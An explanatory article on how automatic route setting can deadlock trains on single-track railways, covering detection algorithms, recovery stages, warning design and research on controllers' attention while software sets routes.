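# Human oversight and fallback procedures in partly automated railways: recovering from a deadlock caused by automatic routing

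## How a partly automated railway is controlled and how it can deadlock

On a partly automated railway, software sets the routes, drives the trains or does both, while people supervise the traffic and take over whatever the software cannot handle. The controller, who supervises from the control room, is called a signaller in Britain, a dispatcher in North America and a traffic controller on some other railways. One situation the software may be unable to resolve is a deadlock, in which trains that are working properly cannot proceed because each needs track that another occupies. People then have to work out what has happened, take over the routing, get the trains past one another and restore the timetable.

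Deadlocks can occur only where trains share track in both directions. On a single-track line, trains can pass only at a loop, a place with a second track. Much of the world's railway is single-track. Only about 11 per cent of the United States network had double track in 2015, according to Oriolo and Russo Russo (2024) in *Avoiding Deadlocks via Weak Deadlock Sets*. Luteberget (2021), in *Improving Online Railway Deadlock Detection using a Partial Order Reduction*, writes that deadlocks are very infrequent in Europe, where fairly short passenger trains dominate, but a more pressing problem in North America, where freight trains can be much longer. That comparison concerns railways where people choose the routes. For automatic routing, Luteberget's concern is that the exact calculation is so hard that practical systems may rely on approximations, which in general cannot guarantee that trains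 will avoid deadlock.

### The layers of control

Several systems turn a timetable into train movements. Traffic management is the work of deciding which trains run, in what order they use each stretch of line, and what to change when one is late. Automatic route setting software carries out this plan, using the timetable and train positions to request routes. Each request goes to the interlocking, the safety system that rejects conflicting routes. Automatic train protection brakes any train that exceeds its permitted speed or its limit of authority, the point up to which it has permission to run. Some trains also have automatic train operation (ATO), which accelerates and brakes in place of the driver.

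The interlocking is by far the oldest of these. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson note in *Impact of Automation* that British railways have had mechanical interlockings since the 1800s, and that computer-based ones do the same job. According to Luteberget, when an interlocking is commanded to send a train from one signal to the next, it reserves the track between them for that train alone, along with any neighbouring track that must be kept clear. It reserves the whole stretch at once and can release it in parts behind the train. These reservations prevent collisions and derailments, but the interlocking does not check whether the train will be able to leave again once it reaches the next signal.

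Who or what else makes that check depends on how the controller works. Balfe and colleagues compared three arrangements in a simulator. In manual working, the controller identifies each train, looks up its route and timing, checks for conflicts with other trains, and then chooses and sets a route. With "auto-routes", the software sends every train reaching a given point along one fixed path, and the controller has to cancel that path for any train that should go elsewhere. With full automatic route setting, the software does all the tasks the controller does in manual working, including deciding which train goes first when two conflict. The interlocking carried out its safety check automatically in all three. Responsibility for looking ahead therefore moves from the controller to the software when the software takes over the decision about routes.

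These systems differ greatly in whether and how a person can overrule them. Young (2019), in *Railway automation*, distinguishes "hard" automation, in which the machine has ultimate authority, from "soft" automation, in which the person has it. Young, an inspector at Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, considers hard automation acceptable for protection that works in the background and advises soft automation for systems that take over some of the control.

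Route setting and traffic management are soft in this sense. A controller can withdraw a train from automatic route setting, or stop the software from using a particular signal, and set the route by hand. Managers can also replace the plan. People still do much of this replanning. In *How do principles for human-centred automation apply to Disruption Management Decision Support?*, Golightly and Dadashi describe automated route setting as routine and automated help with managing disruption as far less common.

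ATO is also soft, although the driver can override it immediately only to brake, and must switch to manual driving to speed the train up. The European Train Control System (ETCS) is Europe's standard protection system, and its handbook for drivers covers ATO in a chapter by the European Railway Agency, *Automatic Driving (AD)*. Only the driver can engage ATO. Any brake command from the driver or an onboard safety system overrides and disengages it. If the driver pushes the lever to accelerate, the equipment ignores the command and sounds a warning until the driver returns the lever to neutral. ATO also disengages when its routing data disagree with those of ETCS, so if a controller sends a train over an unplanned track during a recovery, the driver may have to drive it manually.

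Under the rules in the European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, a driver may override automatic protection to pass an end of authority (EOA), the point where the train must stop, only after receiving a formal instruction from the controller. From then on, the driver is fully responsible for driving the train. In the mode that normally follows, described in the agency's *Staff responsible (SR)*, the equipment still enforces a maximum speed and a maximum distance, and guards against movement in the direction opposite to the one the train faces. The driver normally has to run on sight, slowly enough to stop within the distance that is visibly clear.

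The interlocking is the strictest layer, and controllers do not make it grant a conflicting route. They can authorise a driver to move without a route from the interlocking, but people must then make the checks it would have made. Under the handbook, a driver moving under staff responsibility must check that the track is free and that the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another, are in the correct position.

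### Grades of automation

Railways use grades of automation (GoA) to describe how much of the driving a machine does. The table combines the international standard with a description of what staff do at each grade. The standard is reproduced in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from the British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. The description of staff roles is by Niels Brandenburger of the German Aerospace Center, in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation*. The standard also has a grade 0, for trains that run on sight with no automatic protection.

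| Grade | Who drives | Who handles failures | Who is on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | The driver, under automatic train protection | The driver, with the controller | A driver in the cab |
| GoA2 | ATO, once the driver has engaged it | The driver, who resumes manual driving, with the controller | A driver in the cab |
| GoA3 | ATO | The attendant on the train, with the controller | An attendant, who need not be in the cab |
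| GoA4 | ATO | Automatic systems, control-room staff or both | No staff needed |

Young gives London Underground's Central line as an example of GoA2 and the Docklands Light Railway, also in London, as an example of GoA3. Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025) report in *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, a study for the European Union's rail research programme, that the Sydney Metro and the M3 and M4 lines of the Copenhagen Metro run at GoA4. Most of the GoA4 lines they found were metros, and none was a main line.

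The sources disagree on some cells of the table. The regulator's copy of the standard marks acceleration and braking at GoA2 as a staff responsibility, whereas Brandenburger assigns them to ATO. The table's key partly explains this difference, since a technical system may carry out a task for which staff remain responsible. Descriptions of GoA4 are less consistent. Lamm and colleagues at one point describe it as running without any human operator, on board or remote, but later add that control-centre staff can always intervene in an emergency. The standard also allows control-centre staff to handle emergencies, and the regulator assumes in its guidance that somebody will. The guidance lists three ways to recover an unattended train that has failed: a qualified person drives it from a console on board, an operator drives it remotely from a control room, or another train comes to fetch it.

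A grade of automation describes the train, not its routing. Lamm and colleagues point out that the definition excludes train planning and signalling, and that a railway can combine automatic route setting with any grade. For example, London Underground installed its first route-setting machine at Kennington in 1958, according to Rail Engineer, an industry magazine. The machine read the timetable from holes punched in a roll of plastic and came into use a decade before the Victoria line opened with ATO. British Rail added computerised route setting to its new electronic control centres from 1989. The practice is still spreading on main lines. Railway Gazette reported its introduction at the Three Bridges control centre in southern England, and Rail UK dates that introduction to December 2022.

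A line on which every train has a driver can still have fully automatic routing, and its trains can deadlock in the same way as unattended trains. The grade of automation (GoA) affects how the railway recovers. At GoA1 or GoA2, every blocked train has somebody in the cab who can talk to the controller, look at the track and drive. At GoA4, the controller may first have to send somebody to the train, unless the railway can drive its trains remotely.

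### Four trains and three loops

A small example shows how sound decisions can together cause a deadlock. A single-track line has three loops, which from west to east are O, P and Q. Each loop has two tracks, and each track holds one train. Eastbound trains E1 and E2 stand at P, and westbound trains W1 and W2 stand at Q, so both loops are full. Loop O is empty.

Before W2 arrived at Q, E1 and E2 were at P, W1 was at Q with a free track beside it, and W2 was waiting east of Q. The line was still workable. If W2 had stayed there, E1 could have run to the free track at Q, W1 could have taken the track E1 had left at P, and W2 could then have entered Q. But the software requested a route for W2 into Q, and the interlocking granted it because the track was free and no other route conflicted with the request. Once W2 had arrived, both eastbound trains needed a track at Q and both westbound trains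 needed one at P, but both loops were full.

Each route that brought the four trains there was safe from collisions, but none of the trains can now advance to the next loop.

### What counts as a deadlock

A deadlock is a state in which no sequence of permitted moves lets every train finish its journey. Oriolo and Russo Russo make this exact with a model in which trains occupy places, each place $v$ has room for $b(v)$ trains, and each train follows a given route. If $\sigma(v)$ is the number of trains now at $v$, a train may move there only when $\sigma(v) < b(v)$. Trains are stuck when there is a set of places, which the authors call a strong deadlock set, with two properties:

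- every place in the set is full, so that $\sigma(v) = b(v)$;
- for every train standing in the set, the next place on its route is also in the set.

P and Q form such a set. Each has room for two trains and is full. E1 and E2 must move to Q next, and W1 and W2 must move to P. Loop O is empty, but the westbound trains can't use it because they would have to pass through P to reach it.

A state is bound to deadlock if trains can still move but every permitted sequence of moves ends in deadlock. Luteberget gives an example with four two-track stations joined by single track, and two long trains approaching each other from opposite ends. Both have clear track ahead and can run for some time, but they are too long to pass each other at any of the stations, so they will block each other wherever they meet. Algorithms can detect such states, but the computing time they need depends heavily on the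 layout.

Other stoppages look much like a deadlock on a control-room screen but need different remedies. Waiting resolves congestion, because the trains causing the delay will eventually move, but it does not resolve a deadlock. Luteberget's test for deadlock therefore ignores speed, acceleration and braking, and checks only whether some order of moves would get every train to its destination. The test does take train length into account, because length determines whether a train has fully cleared the track behind it.

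A broken-down train cannot move even when the line ahead is open. The Office of Rail and Road's guidance treats an unattended train that has stopped between stations as "failed in service" if it cannot confirm within a set time that it is safe to move, and staff then start the recovery procedure. By contrast, all four trains in the example are fit to run, so an engineer would find nothing to repair. A breakdown can also contribute to a deadlock, because a failed train on one track of a loop takes up room that other trains may need to pass.

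In a protective stop, a person or safety system halts the trains because of a danger, and the trains can continue along the same routes once the danger has gone. Under the procedure in the European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)*, the controller revokes the order to stand still, if there was one, and issues a new authorisation to move. At P and Q there is no order to revoke, and there may be no fault for the equipment to report. An ATO train that stops short of its next station holds its brakes on until it has authority to move, and the handbook lists this among the ordinary functions of ATO.

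Whether trains are deadlocked depends on which moves are permitted. In Oriolo and Russo Russo's model, trains can only move forward along their routes, so the four trains at P and Q can never leave. If E2 could reverse to O, it would free a track at P for W1. *Computationally Efficient Dynamic Traffic Optimization Of Railway Systems* (2021) defines a deadlock as a situation in which trains cannot pass or reach their destination "without at least one reversing". Luteberget expects that staff will typically have to resort to extraordinary measures and push or pull trains backwards out of the blocked area. Two trains that are too long to pass at any station might also be able to pass if staff uncoupled one of them and stored the parts separately.

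The same four trains can therefore be deadlocked for the routing software but only awkwardly placed for the controller, who is permitted more moves. But a reversal needs its own procedure, because ETCS guards against backward movement even when a driver is running under staff responsibility. The train also needs free track to reverse into. If the software keeps sending eastbound trains up the line until they fill O, E2 can no longer back out of P, and resolving the deadlock takes several reversals instead of one.

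### The stages of recovery

Recovery time runs from the automation's error to the return of the planned service, and has six stages. In the example, it starts when the software requests the route for W2 into Q, perhaps some minutes before anything looks wrong.

| Stage | It ends when | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | A person realises that traffic is not moving as it should | The controller sees that no train has left P or Q |
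| Diagnosing | The controller knows which trains block which, and has ruled out other causes | The controller finds two full loops whose trains need each other's tracks |
| Taking control | A person, and no longer the software, decides the routes in the area | The controller stops automatic routing towards O, P and Q |
| Authorising movement | A driver or remote operator has permission for a particular move | E2's driver receives permission to go back to O |
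| Moving trains | Every train can continue by ordinary routes | E2 clears P and the other trains begin to pass |
| Restoring service | Trains and crews are back on plan and the automation is back in use | The timetable and automatic routing are running again |

Takeover time, a common measure in automation research, is narrower. It runs from the request or need for human control to the person's first effective action, so it ends well before most of the recovery work begins. If it is measured from an alarm, it also leaves out any time the error went unnoticed before the alarm sounded.

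Some of the six stages can overlap, so the total time can be shorter than the sum of their durations. A controller can diagnose the fault and take control at the same time, and has good reason to stop the automatic routing before fully understanding the fault, because every further train the software sends towards the loops uses up room. If diagnosis takes ten minutes and switching off the automatic routing takes two of those ten, the two stages together take ten minutes, not twelve. Authorising and moving alternate, because each unusual movement needs its own permission, but the controller can prepare the move for W1 while E2 is on its way back to O. Staff can start planning the restored service even earlier, working out new departure times and finding relief crews while the trains are standing at P and Q.

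Other steps must happen in order. No train may move before its own authorisation is complete. The controller must also have control of the track before authorising an unusual move over it. A train that reverses on a spoken or written instruction may have no route reserved for it in the interlocking, and the software could then request a route for another train over the same rails. Noticing the deadlock comes before all the human work, so it is the one stage that nobody can shorten by working in parallel, though a warning can shorten it. If the controller learns while the trains are still running that they are bound to deadlock, the diagnosis and the plan for the reversal can be ready by the time they stop.

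## Spotting a deadlock before the last safe decision has passed

A state that is not bound to deadlock is called safe: at least one sequence of permitted moves gets every train to its destination. Doshi, Tripathi and colleagues, in *Linear-Time Optimal Deadlock Detection for Efficient Scheduling in Multi-Track Railway Networks*, define safety recursively:

$$\text{SAFE}(s) \iff s = \varnothing \ \text{ or some permitted move leads from } s \text{ to an } s' \text{ with } \text{SAFE}(s')$$

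Here $s$ lists the trains still on the line and their positions, and $\varnothing$ means that every train has arrived. Trains in this model only move forward, so each move brings one train a place nearer to its destination, and the moves must eventually end. No move leads from a state that is bound to deadlock back to a safe one, so every deadlock reached from a safe state has a last safe decision, after which no ordinary routing choice can prevent it.

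### Ten minutes to hold a train

In the example with loops O, P and Q, the last safe decision depends on which train arrives last. Suppose that it is E2 this time, not W2. E1 stands at P with a free track beside it, W1 and W2 fill Q, and E2 has just left O for P. The state is still safe. If E2 enters P, the four trains deadlock. If the controller holds E2 at the signal outside P, no train needs to reverse:

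| Move | Between O and P | At P | At Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller holds E2 | E2 | E1 and a free track | W1, W2 |
| W1 runs to P | E2 | E1, W1 | W2 and a free track |
| E1 runs to Q | E2 | W1 and a free track | W2, E1 |
| E2 takes E1's old track | Empty | W1, E2 | W2, E1 |
| W1 leaves for O | W1, until it reaches O | E2 and a free track | W2, E1 |

If O and P are 10 km apart and E2 runs at 60 km/h, the controller has at most 10 minutes to act after E2 leaves O. If E2 needs a kilometre to brake, the order to stop has to take effect a minute before E2 would reach P. The software may also request the route into P well before E2 gets there, and the controller then has to cancel a route that the interlocking has already granted. A warning that appears when E2 is halfway leaves less than five minutes. It would be better to run the check before E2 leaves O, because E2 could wait there without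 occupying the single track.

### How routing software creates a deadlock

Planning every journey to its end can take too long, so routing software may plan only the next part of each one. A plan can then work for the part it covers and still lead to a deadlock. *Computationally Efficient Dynamic Traffic Optimization Of Railway Systems* gives an example with three trains, two of which join a single-track line from separate branches while the third comes the other way. The planner covers the next two or three places on each route and finds a plan without conflicts. The trains follow it exactly and on time, and the planner's running times are perfectly accurate, but the trains still deadlock. Software that planned only one loop ahead would likewise send E2 into P, because the track there is free.

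The paper's remedy is to extend the plan until it ends with every train at a stopping place and at least one free track at each. From there the trains can always move on one at a time, so the next plan has a workable starting point.

Keeping an old order of trains can also cause trouble when circumstances have changed part of the order and the software keeps the rest. Delay alone does not make a workable order fail, because the trains will all get through, though late, if each waits for its turn at every piece of track. In another example from the same paper, an existing plan sends one train over a single-track section ahead of a second. Once the planner takes into account more of the other trains' journeys, the only workable order is the reverse. The two trains still have time to swap at a passing place, but software that kept the old order would not swap them. On the line through P, the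 timetable for departures from O might depend on W1 having already left P. If W1 is late and the software still sends E2 on time, it keeps the planned order at O but breaks it at P.

If the database understates a train's length, the software can plan for it to be passed in a loop that is too short. For example, if a loop holds 650 m of train and a 700 m train is recorded as 600 m, the software will plan for another train to pass it there, but the last 50 m of the 700 m train will still be on the single track. A deadlock check that used the same wrong length would also approve the plan. Such errors matter because most real deadlocks involve only two long trains that have missed the last place where they could have met, according to *Easy Cases of Deadlock Detection in Train Scheduling* (Dal Sasso, Lamorgese and colleagues, 2022).

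Some software makes routing decisions for one train or one junction at a time. Doshi and colleagues show how this fails with three places in a row, where only the middle one has a free track. Sending a train from the left into that track causes a deadlock, while sending one from the right avoids it. Both moves are available and make progress, so a rule based on only one junction provides no basis for choosing the train from the right.

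### Real cases and simulated ones

There are few published cases of routing software deadlocking trains on a real railway. *Easy Cases of Deadlock Detection in Train Scheduling* describes deadlocks in general as rare and attributes most of them to human error. A later paper by the same group, *A 0,1 Linear Programming Approach to Deadlock Detection and Management in Railways* (2025), adds that deadlocks "do occur from time to time" and cause significant knock-on delays. Neither statement gives a rate for deadlocks caused by automatic routing.

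The scarcity is weak evidence that such software is safe, because few railways have let software make these decisions. Knutsen and colleagues (2026) write that people still reschedule trains manually in most of the world. The exceptions they know of are two American freight railroads, Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, and some sections of line in Switzerland. Union Pacific's dispatching tool includes deadlock detection, so its record could not show how software without it would perform.

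Simulators provide many more cases. Flatland is an open-source simulator in which trains move from cell to cell on a grid, and researchers use it to train software agents as dispatchers. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) tested several dispatching methods in Flatland. The team, which included staff of the Swiss railway SBB, did the work for AI4REALNET, a European project on artificial intelligence in railways, power grids and other networks. They ran each method 50 times at each of five levels of difficulty, from 7 trains to 80, with random breakdowns. They counted a train as deadlocked if it could not move for the rest of the run.

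Their own method uses one learned policy to decide when a train may enter the network and another to route it afterwards. With 80 trains, an average of no more than four, or 5 per cent, ended in deadlock. But only about half the trains reached their destinations, and many never started because the entry policy held them back until too little time remained for the journey. When the team kept the learned routing but released trains greedily, the method did just as well with up to 10 trains. In heavier traffic, its deadlock rate rose to about that of a method that was greedy throughout. Much of the protection against deadlock in dense traffic therefore came from keeping trains out of the network, as the controller keeps E2 out of P.

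These rates are useful for comparing dispatching methods, but not for predicting how often real trains will deadlock. All trains ran at the same speed on maps no larger than about 35 cells by 35, with perfect communication, and agents had five commands, none of which was to reverse. The team chose equal speeds to crowd the network. At the peak, about 64 of the 80 trains were active at once, compared with 46 when speeds were mixed.

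Even a low deadlock rate leaves some deadlocks, so other researchers try to rule them out altogether. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) test their method in environments including Flatland, where the safety rule is that no trains may deadlock. The method uses a "shield" that removes unsafe actions from an agent's choices before it acts. Separate shields can be too cautious. If two trains approach the same free track and each shield must allow for anything the other train might do, both trains have to wait. Adalat and colleagues have the agents follow a contract, proved safe as a whole, that commits one train to waiting so that the other can go.

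### Why the check is hard in general and easy with two tracks

Deciding whether a state is bound to deadlock is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve many other problems for which nobody has a fast method. The check is quick because a solution is a list of moves, no longer than the total number of places the trains still have to visit. Finding a solution is hard because one train has to go first wherever two opposing trains need the same single track, and a choice at one loop can rule out choices at the next. Twenty such choices allow more than a million combinations. Doshi and colleagues trace the proof to a 1977 paper by Araki and others, who showed how to turn 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, into a question about deadlock.

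How hard it is to spot a deadlock in time depends on the shape of the network and how many trains each place can hold. Oriolo and Russo Russo summarise the known results. If every place holds one train, the problem is hard on a grid but easy on a network that branches without forming rings. If places hold different numbers of trains, up to three, it is hard even on this kind of branching network. If every place holds at least two, it is easy on any network, because a waiting train never blocks a whole place and others can get by.

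For this last case Doshi and colleagues give a test whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of trains. It applies when every station and every section between stations has at least two tracks, and it needs only the present and next place of each train:

1. Draw an arrow from each train's present place to its next one.
2. Mark every place that has a free track.
3. Work backwards along the arrows from the marked places, and mark every place from which an arrow leads to a marked one.
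4. If a full place is still unmarked at the end, the state is bound to deadlock. Otherwise it is safe.

The test works because a train that moves into a free track leaves another free track behind it, so the free space can move backwards through the traffic like the gap in a sliding-tile puzzle. Before E2 enters P, the state passes because the arrows from Q lead to P, which has a free track. Afterwards, the state fails because P and Q are both full and their arrows lead only to each other.

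The line in the example does not strictly meet the condition, because it has single track between the loops. Doshi and colleagues treat an empty single-track section as just a connection between two places, provided that any train entering it runs through to a place with several tracks before another train moves. The answer is still correct for this line, because E1 could leave P towards Q but would then be blocked by the westbound trains facing it.

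The shortcut can give a false warning on a ring. Oriolo and Russo Russo describe three two-track places, all full, joined in a triangle by single track, with every train going round in the same direction. The four-step test would report a deadlock because none of the three places has a free track. But one train can pull out onto the single track, making room for the next, and all of them get through.

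### Searching for a way out with partial-order reduction

Railways that mix loops with single track need a more general check. Luteberget represents the line as a series of snapshots in which each piece of track is either free or held by a particular train. Logical constraints rule out anything the interlocking or the trains could not do. For example, two trains cannot hold conflicting track, and a train releases a piece of track only when it holds enough track ahead to fit its full length. A SAT solver, a program that finds true-or-false values to satisfy a logical formula, then searches for a series of snapshots in which every train arrives.

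Finding one such series proves that the state is safe. Proving that it is bound to deadlock takes much more work, because the solver has to exclude every possible series, including those in which the trains creep forward one signal at a time. Luteberget shortens this proof in stages:

1. The simplest version adds one snapshot at a time, up to the largest number of separate route allocations the trains could need. It can report a deadlock only when it reaches that limit.
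2. The next version requires at least one train to gain a new route in every snapshot. If that becomes impossible before all the trains have arrived, the state is bound to deadlock and the search can stop early.
3. The final version also requires each train to take a route as soon as it can. A train may take a route later only if another train was holding conflicting track in the snapshot before.

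The final rule is partial-order reduction. If two trains are far apart, it makes no difference which moves first, so plans that differ only in this way are the same plan. Only the order of moves that compete for the same track matters. This is a partial order because it leaves the other moves unranked. The rule requires every move to happen as early as possible, which keeps one version of each plan and discards the duplicates. The rule loses no distinct solution, because a train that moves later than necessary could always have moved earlier.

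Luteberget tested the three versions on two opposing trains that were too long to pass each other at any station. With 10 stations, the simplest version had not produced an answer after 60 seconds, and the second took 35.9 seconds. The final version took less than a hundredth of a second and used three snapshots. With 100 stations, it still used only three snapshots.

### Searching for circular waits

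Luteberget and Mannino, in *Deadlock Detection in Real-Time Railway Dispatching Using SMT*, drop the snapshots. Their 2026 method describes each train's journey separately and compares two journeys only where they need the same track. SMT, or satisfiability modulo theories, combines a SAT solver with another kind of reasoning, in this case simple arithmetic. The method works as follows:

1. The solver chooses a path for each train and, wherever two paths overlap, which train goes first.
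2. It gives every arrival a number for its place in the order. If arrival $a$ must come before arrival $b$, then $u_b - u_a \geq 1$.
3. It checks whether these inequalities form a circle, in which each arrival has to wait for the one before it.
4. If they do, it forbids that combination of choices and tries another.
5. If it finds a combination without a circle, the state is safe and the numbers give a workable order. If it runs out of combinations, the state is bound to deadlock.

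Suppose that E2 has entered P and that E1 and W1 are to take each other's tracks. Let $u$ be the number for E1's arrival at Q and $v$ the number for W1's arrival at P. E1 can arrive only after W1 has left, and W1 only after E1 has left. If we ignore the single track between the loops, these conditions give $u - v \geq 1$ and $v - u \geq 1$. Adding the two gives $0 \geq 2$, which is impossible. Other track assignments produce other circles, some of which involve all four trains.

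Luteberget and Mannino found that 92 per cent of the circles the solver eliminated in their tests had fewer than ten links, and the most common length was four. They suggest that the shortness of the circles may explain the method's speed.

The method needs a central view of all trains in a region and a complete description of their possible movements. It does not cover trains that cannot move because of a missing crew, a limit on electric power or a conflict over platforms.

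### Counting trains on a metro

Metro trains repeat a limited set of journeys over a fixed layout, so designers can work out in advance where deadlocks could form. *Ten Diverse Formal Models for a CBTC Automatic Train Supervision System* (Mazzanti and Ferrari, 2018) describes such a method for automatic train supervision, the software that dispatches and routes metro trains. Mazzanti and Ferrari studied part of a layout with eight trains and found two critical sections, each a ring of eight places. Eight trains in one ring could deadlock, so the software never admits more than seven.

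Each ring has a counter. Each train's planned journey lists how every move changes a ring's counter, which is plus one for entering the ring, minus one for leaving it and zero otherwise. Before a train moves, the software adds that move's change to the current count. If the result is more than seven, the train waits.

Checking a counter against its limit takes one addition and one comparison while trains are running. The heavy computation comes earlier, when the designers check that the counters prevent every deadlock. Mazzanti and Ferrari modelled the system in ten verification tools and examined all 1,636,535 reachable states. When they raised the limit from seven to eight, deadlocks became possible. They had divided a larger network into three parts to keep the check manageable, and this layout was one of them.

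The equivalent rule for P and Q would allow no more than three trains in the two loops combined. It would keep E2 out, but it would also block a fourth eastbound train when the line ahead was clear and no westbound trains were coming.

The table gives the size of each test and the time it took.

| Method | Size of the test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Luteberget, partial-order reduction | 20 benchmark cases with 2 to 7 trains and 14 to 70 routes | At most 0.19 seconds |
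| Luteberget, partial-order reduction | 2 long trains, 100 stations and 800 routes | 0.28 seconds |
| Luteberget and Mannino, SMT | 20 real-world cases with 2 to 9 trains and 35 to 837 routes | At most 0.09 seconds |
| Mazzanti and Ferrari, design check | 8 trains and 1,636,535 states | From 2.9 seconds to 32 minutes, depending on the tool; one tool could not finish |

Luteberget considers a check useful on a running railway if it typically finishes within a limit of 10 to 60 seconds. An earlier method based on integer programming took more than 60 seconds on 7 of his 20 cases, although on different hardware. Both newer methods finish well within the limit, and the choice between them hardly matters for a controller with ten minutes to act.

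It is still unclear whether detection works at full scale. According to *Solving train scheduling problems* (Mannino, 2025), about 1,000 trains run on Union Pacific at any time, but the largest test case had nine. Since most deadlocks involve only two trains, checking one region at a time should catch the usual kind, but a deadlock that forms across the boundary between two regions could escape both regions' checks.

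### What a warning should show

The check is most useful before the software commits to a decision, as Luteberget and Mannino intend. The software would test the state as if E2 were already in P, find that it was bound to deadlock and not request the route. The controller still needs warnings when the check runs separately from the routing software, or when something other than a routing decision makes the state unsafe, such as a train breaking down in a loop.

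A warning should first make clear whether the last safe decision has passed. If there is still time, the controller needs to know which train to hold, where and by when. After that point, the controller can no longer hold E2 outside P and has to plan a reversal. Suppose E2 leaves O at 10:00 and needs the final minute to brake. A useful warning might read: "Hold E2 outside P before 10:09. Otherwise P and Q will be full and E1, E2, W1 and W2 will block one another. A workable order is W1 to P, E1 to Q, E2 to P, then W1 to O."

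The software can supply most of this. When the SMT method finds that a state is safe, it has also found a workable order, which the controller can check by following it on the track diagram. When it finds a deadlock, there is no order to show, only circular waits. A single circle of four links would fit on a screen, but it would not prove the deadlock, because the proof has to rule out every alternative. In one test case with four trains, the solver went through 2,217 rounds of adding constraints. The display would therefore have to pick out the few trains and tracks at the centre of the problem. It could also suggest where to hold the other trains, since the method that Dal Sasso and colleagues published in 2025 works out safe places for trains to wait.

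Luteberget and Mannino measured computing time, but not whether a warning helps controllers act sooner or make better decisions. The AI4REALNET project may produce evidence on this. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it has built a display tool for operators and set out 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios, with protocols for assessing workload and trust.

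### The cost of false warnings

Doshi and colleagues' experiment gives an idea of how much delay false warnings cause when software acts on all of them. They ran the same scheduling program with three different rules for judging which moves were safe. The cautious rule lets a train stop only where at least one other track remains free, so it rejects some safe moves. The greedy rule accepts a move if the train would still have at least two ways forward, so it allows some dangerous moves. The exact rule is the four-step test. The trains and timetables came from three parts of the Indian network. The team made ten versions of each timetable, shifting each train's journey at random by up to 30 minutes. The table shows the average delay per departure.

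| Part of the network | Cautious rule | Greedy rule | Exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajmer, mostly multi-track | 4.8 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| Kanpur, mostly multi-track | 1.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Konkan, mostly single-track between stations | 60.3 minutes | 42.2 minutes | 42.6 minutes |

Needless caution delayed the average departure by almost 18 minutes on the Konkan line, but by less than a minute on the other two. The greedy rule caused no deadlocks on these three lines, but it did on three of the eight artificial networks that the team also tested. The exact rule caused no deadlocks on any of the lines or networks. These delays are simulated, but they suggest that false warnings cause the most delay on single-track lines, which are also the most exposed to deadlock.

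With a person in charge, a single false warning does little harm. Holding E2 for a few minutes is far less disruptive than a deadlock, which *Easy Cases of Deadlock Detection in Train Scheduling* describes as often requiring new crew schedules and complex switching moves. But deadlocks are rare. If one routing decision in 10,000 would cause a deadlock, and a check catches it but also wrongly flags one safe decision in 100, controllers would see about 100 false warnings for every true one. They would have good reason to doubt the next warning, and the false ones would add to any existing alarm overload.

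An exact check avoids this problem only when its data are correct. If it has the wrong length for a train, or assumes a train will continue when it is due to terminate at P, it can give a false warning or miss a real deadlock. The warning should also show the lengths, positions and destinations the check used, so the controller can spot a mistake before stopping E2.

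## Alarms, attention and the time controllers take to notice an error

Where no software checks for deadlock, the controller has to use an ordinary track diagram to spot one developing. E2's route into P looks like any other valid route on the screen, and there may be no alarm because no equipment has failed. The controller can see the mistake only by working out where each train has to go next.

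The controller may not know what the software is about to do. *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018), a study of controllers at work, reports that British automatic route setting does not indicate which route it will set. Controllers rely on experience to judge when to step in. They may therefore not see the mistake until the route is set and E2 is already on its way.

Even a complete deadlock can look normal for a while, because trains on a single-track line often stand in loops waiting for others. Suppose waits of up to 15 minutes are common at P. If E2 arrives at 10:10, its wait will not look unusual until 10:25, which is 16 minutes after the last chance to stop it outside the loop. The controller might notice the problem sooner from the trains that arrived earlier, but only if he or she is keeping track of how long each has stood there.

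### Four explanations for a missed error

The table lists four reasons people may miss an error on a screen. These often occur together, but they predict different patterns of mistakes.

| Explanation | What happens | When people would miss most errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm fatigue | So many alarms need no action that people respond slowly or stop responding | When most alarms are false or trivial, even if the controller is fresh and alert |
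| Falling vigilance | Attention weakens during a long spell of watching for something rare | Late in the spell, even if there are few alarms |
| Low workload | The software leaves the controller too little to do | When a quiet period ends suddenly, even early in a shift |
| Excessive trust | The controller relies on the software for more than it can do | When the software makes a rare mistake at a task it usually does well |

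The distinction matters because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. An extra alarm might alert a controller whose vigilance has fallen, but would add to alarm fatigue. More manual work would counter low workload but leave controllers less time to look ahead.

Some railway research on vigilance and low workload concerns drivers. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report*, a study for the European Union's rail research programme, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) compared a driver's tasks at GoA1 and GoA2 on the Swedish Iron Ore Line. They expect the move from driving to monitoring to cause falling vigilance, boredom, loss of skill and slower reactions to failures. They based these predictions on task lists and earlier literature, and recommend checking them with experts or in the field. *A pilot study of low workload in train drivers*, by the British transport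 research organisation TRL, tested a way of keeping drivers occupied on a monotonous simulated journey. The method seemed to raise their workload, as intended, but the training simulator recorded reaction times less precisely than the researchers had hoped.

### What controllers do while the software sets routes

Balfe and colleagues watched 21 British controllers at eight workstations in four control centres. All had used automatic route setting for at least five years. The team made 24 observations, each from 4.30 to 6 p.m., and recorded what the controller was doing every five seconds. Trains ran without disruption in 13 of the observations, and even the worst disruption affected the workstation only slightly.

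| Activity | Average share of time | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Only monitoring | 48% | 16–73% |
| Quiet time, with no signalling work | 22% | 4–66% |
| Planning | 11% | 3–23% |
| Intervening | 9% | 1–19% |
| Communicating | 8% | 0.4–21% |

The controllers watched the screens for an average of 13 seconds at a time when sitting up and 27 seconds when sitting back. Nobody left the workstation for three minutes or more, and the longest anyone at the desk went without doing any signalling work was 4 minutes 35 seconds. If a controller had looked away for that long just as E2 left O, there would still have been more than four minutes left to stop it.

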